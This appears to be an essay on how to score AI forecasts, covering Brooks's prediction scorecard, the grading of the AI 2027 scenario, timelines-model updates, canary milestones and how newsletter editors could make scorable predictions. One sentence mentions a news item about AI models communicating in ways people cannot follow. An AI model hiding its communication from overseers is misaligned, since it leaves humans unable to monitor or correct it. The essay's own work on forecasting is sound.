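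The Ledger's one hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction, in a bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The verdict omits how likely Yudkowsky thought this was. In their original exchange, he put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, and both did better than the superforecasters, but a forecast of 16% would still have earned a poor Brier score of about 0.71.

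We can't fairly compare forecasting tournaments with running records of AI news from this evidence, because few people who keep such records make forecasts that anyone can score. Those who do are unusually willing to commit themselves, and they choose their own questions. A fair comparison would give newsletter writers and a forecasting panel the same fifty questions on the same day.

### Fixing the milestones first

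People who keep running records of AI news can also make systematic forecasts by writing down milestones in advance and using the news to score them.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel and promised to review them every year until 2050. Under the rules in Brooks (2019), he words each prediction as "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. He never edits the original post, even to fix typos, but adds dated comments beside each prediction and marks predictions as correct, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that he had done pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

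Brooks's dates make him accountable, but his "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Someone who expected nothing to ever happen could make the same kind of prediction and be marked correct for decades. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so a near-certainty counts the same as a guess. He settled some definitions only after making his predictions. In 2019, he added that a "driverless" taxi must not have a person operating it remotely, which affects whether today's services count.

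*Hurtling through 2026* avoids two of these problems. It sets two milestones in each of five categories, including video games, logistics and mathematics. It gives the easier milestone in each category about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the harder one about 20%. One of the easier milestones is playing *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. If the probabilities are right, about half of the ten milestones should happen. Nine would suggest faster progress than expected, and two would suggest slower progress, although a single surprise could affect several milestones at once.

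### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a much more detailed attempt. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and others published this scenario in April 2025. It described AI progress through the end of 2027, with many figures that people could check.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) calculates how fast events are moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. If a measure should have reached some level after nine months and takes twelve, its pace is 75%. The paper estimates an overall pace of about 65%. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

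A single grade for a whole scenario depends on many decisions that the grade doesn't show. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised the pace to 75%, or 84% using the median. For METR's time horizon, the pace was 104% against the intended trajectory and 66% against the one on the published graph, which contained an error.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. Its calculation no longer included some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-Bench had been one of the slowest measures, so part of the increase may have come from dropping those predictions. Progress reported in a newsletter can also seem to speed up when the editor changes what to cover.

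They openly reported their misses. The scenario predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and they found no sign that it had. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same weakness in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts held up far better than its political ones. Forecasters who predict benchmark results well may therefore still predict government responses poorly.

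Grading also lets forecasters update their predictions. They write a detailed trajectory, measure how fast events are following it, and shift the remaining dates accordingly. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months. This is harder to do with a collection of headlines, because nobody has said in advance which ones should have appeared by now.

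### When the news surprises a model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues also maintain an explicit model that simulates how AI might speed up its own development under many combinations of assumptions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the estimates in METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4%.

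They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In the middle case among these, companies would prefer automated researchers to the best human ones by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date was later. After considering several other methods, they all thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

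Recording a probability beforehand showed how large the surprise was, which few readers of the same news could measure for themselves. But it doesn't make the new forecast reliable. If fewer than 4% of the simulations fit the evidence, the revised date depends on unusual runs of the model, and the model's authors suspect that some of its assumptions are wrong. The date also depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

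Agreement between methods can also be misleading here. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of calculating one milestone gave almost the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, so they could share his biases. Forecasters have also continued to shift their dates in the same direction despite explicit modelling. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed them in early 2026 moved them earlier.

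### Canaries

Choosing milestones is difficult because many impressive achievements don't lead to further progress. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find the ones that do, and called these milestones canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

In their method, experts first identify the abilities AI would need before it could reach some important outcome. They then draw a map together, with an arrow from each ability to any other that depends on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a canary, since progress on it could lead to progress on several others.

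Experts might agree that an AI system must be able to learn from its own failed experiments before it can plan a research programme, choose between research directions or train its successor. A reliable demonstration of learning from failed experiments would then deserve more attention than a new record on a programming test. TasteVal, the benchmark of experimental skill that led Clark to shorten his timeline, is roughly this kind of evidence, because he had said beforehand that research creativity was what AI lacked.

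The map is only as accurate as the experts' understanding. A map drawn before Deep Blue, for example, might have had many arrows leading from chess to other capabilities. AI can also reach an outcome by a route that isn't on the map. Cremer and Whittlestone's method at least records these assumptions, so people can correct them when a canary fails.

### How to keep a chronicle that someone can score

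Someone keeping a record of AI news who wanted to meet the same standard would first publish a selection rule. The rule should give much the same list whoever applies it, as "every dated prediction about AI capabilities by the chief executives of these eight companies" would. Two editors asked to pick "the loudest predictions" would choose differently.

The record should include failures and corrections, with their dates, because readers who can see them have more reason to trust the rest. AI Forecast Ledger's history of the radiologist prediction shows that it was entered in June 2026, withdrawn the next day for regrading, and restored in July. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised a report after readers objected to its account of a question in which panellists had predicted one another's judgements.

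News items also need a clear connection to the milestones. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) separates daily news from graded predictions. For each news item, it quotes an archived source and lists the predictions the item "bears on". These links can be loose; one item, about AI models communicating in ways that people can't follow, was linked to three predictions, including one about superhuman coding. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) has a harder task because it follows an essay by Dario Amodei that gives few firm dates. It scores 18 predictions from 0 to 100 and describes these scores as judgements. Preventing infectious disease scores 31, but nothing in the measles stories listed below that score would lead another person to the same number.

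Most importantly, the chronicler would give dated probabilities before the results are known. An editor reporting Anthropic's latest index figures could add a 30% chance that an internal model will score above 205 by May 2027. One such forecast proves little. If an editor makes twenty independent forecasts at 70%, about fourteen should come true, but ten to eighteen would be compatible with good judgement. A weekly newsletter with one forecast per issue would, within a year or two, have enough forecasts to show serious overconfidence.

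Systematic forecasting has become much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with its best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters were ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to less conventional questions.

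The editor of a running record could therefore publish three probabilities for each question: her own, one from an AI system that had read the same news, and one from extending the trend. The participants in FRI's 2022 tournament couldn't beat trend extrapolation. An editor who beat it over a hundred questions would have good evidence that her reading of the news improved her forecasts.
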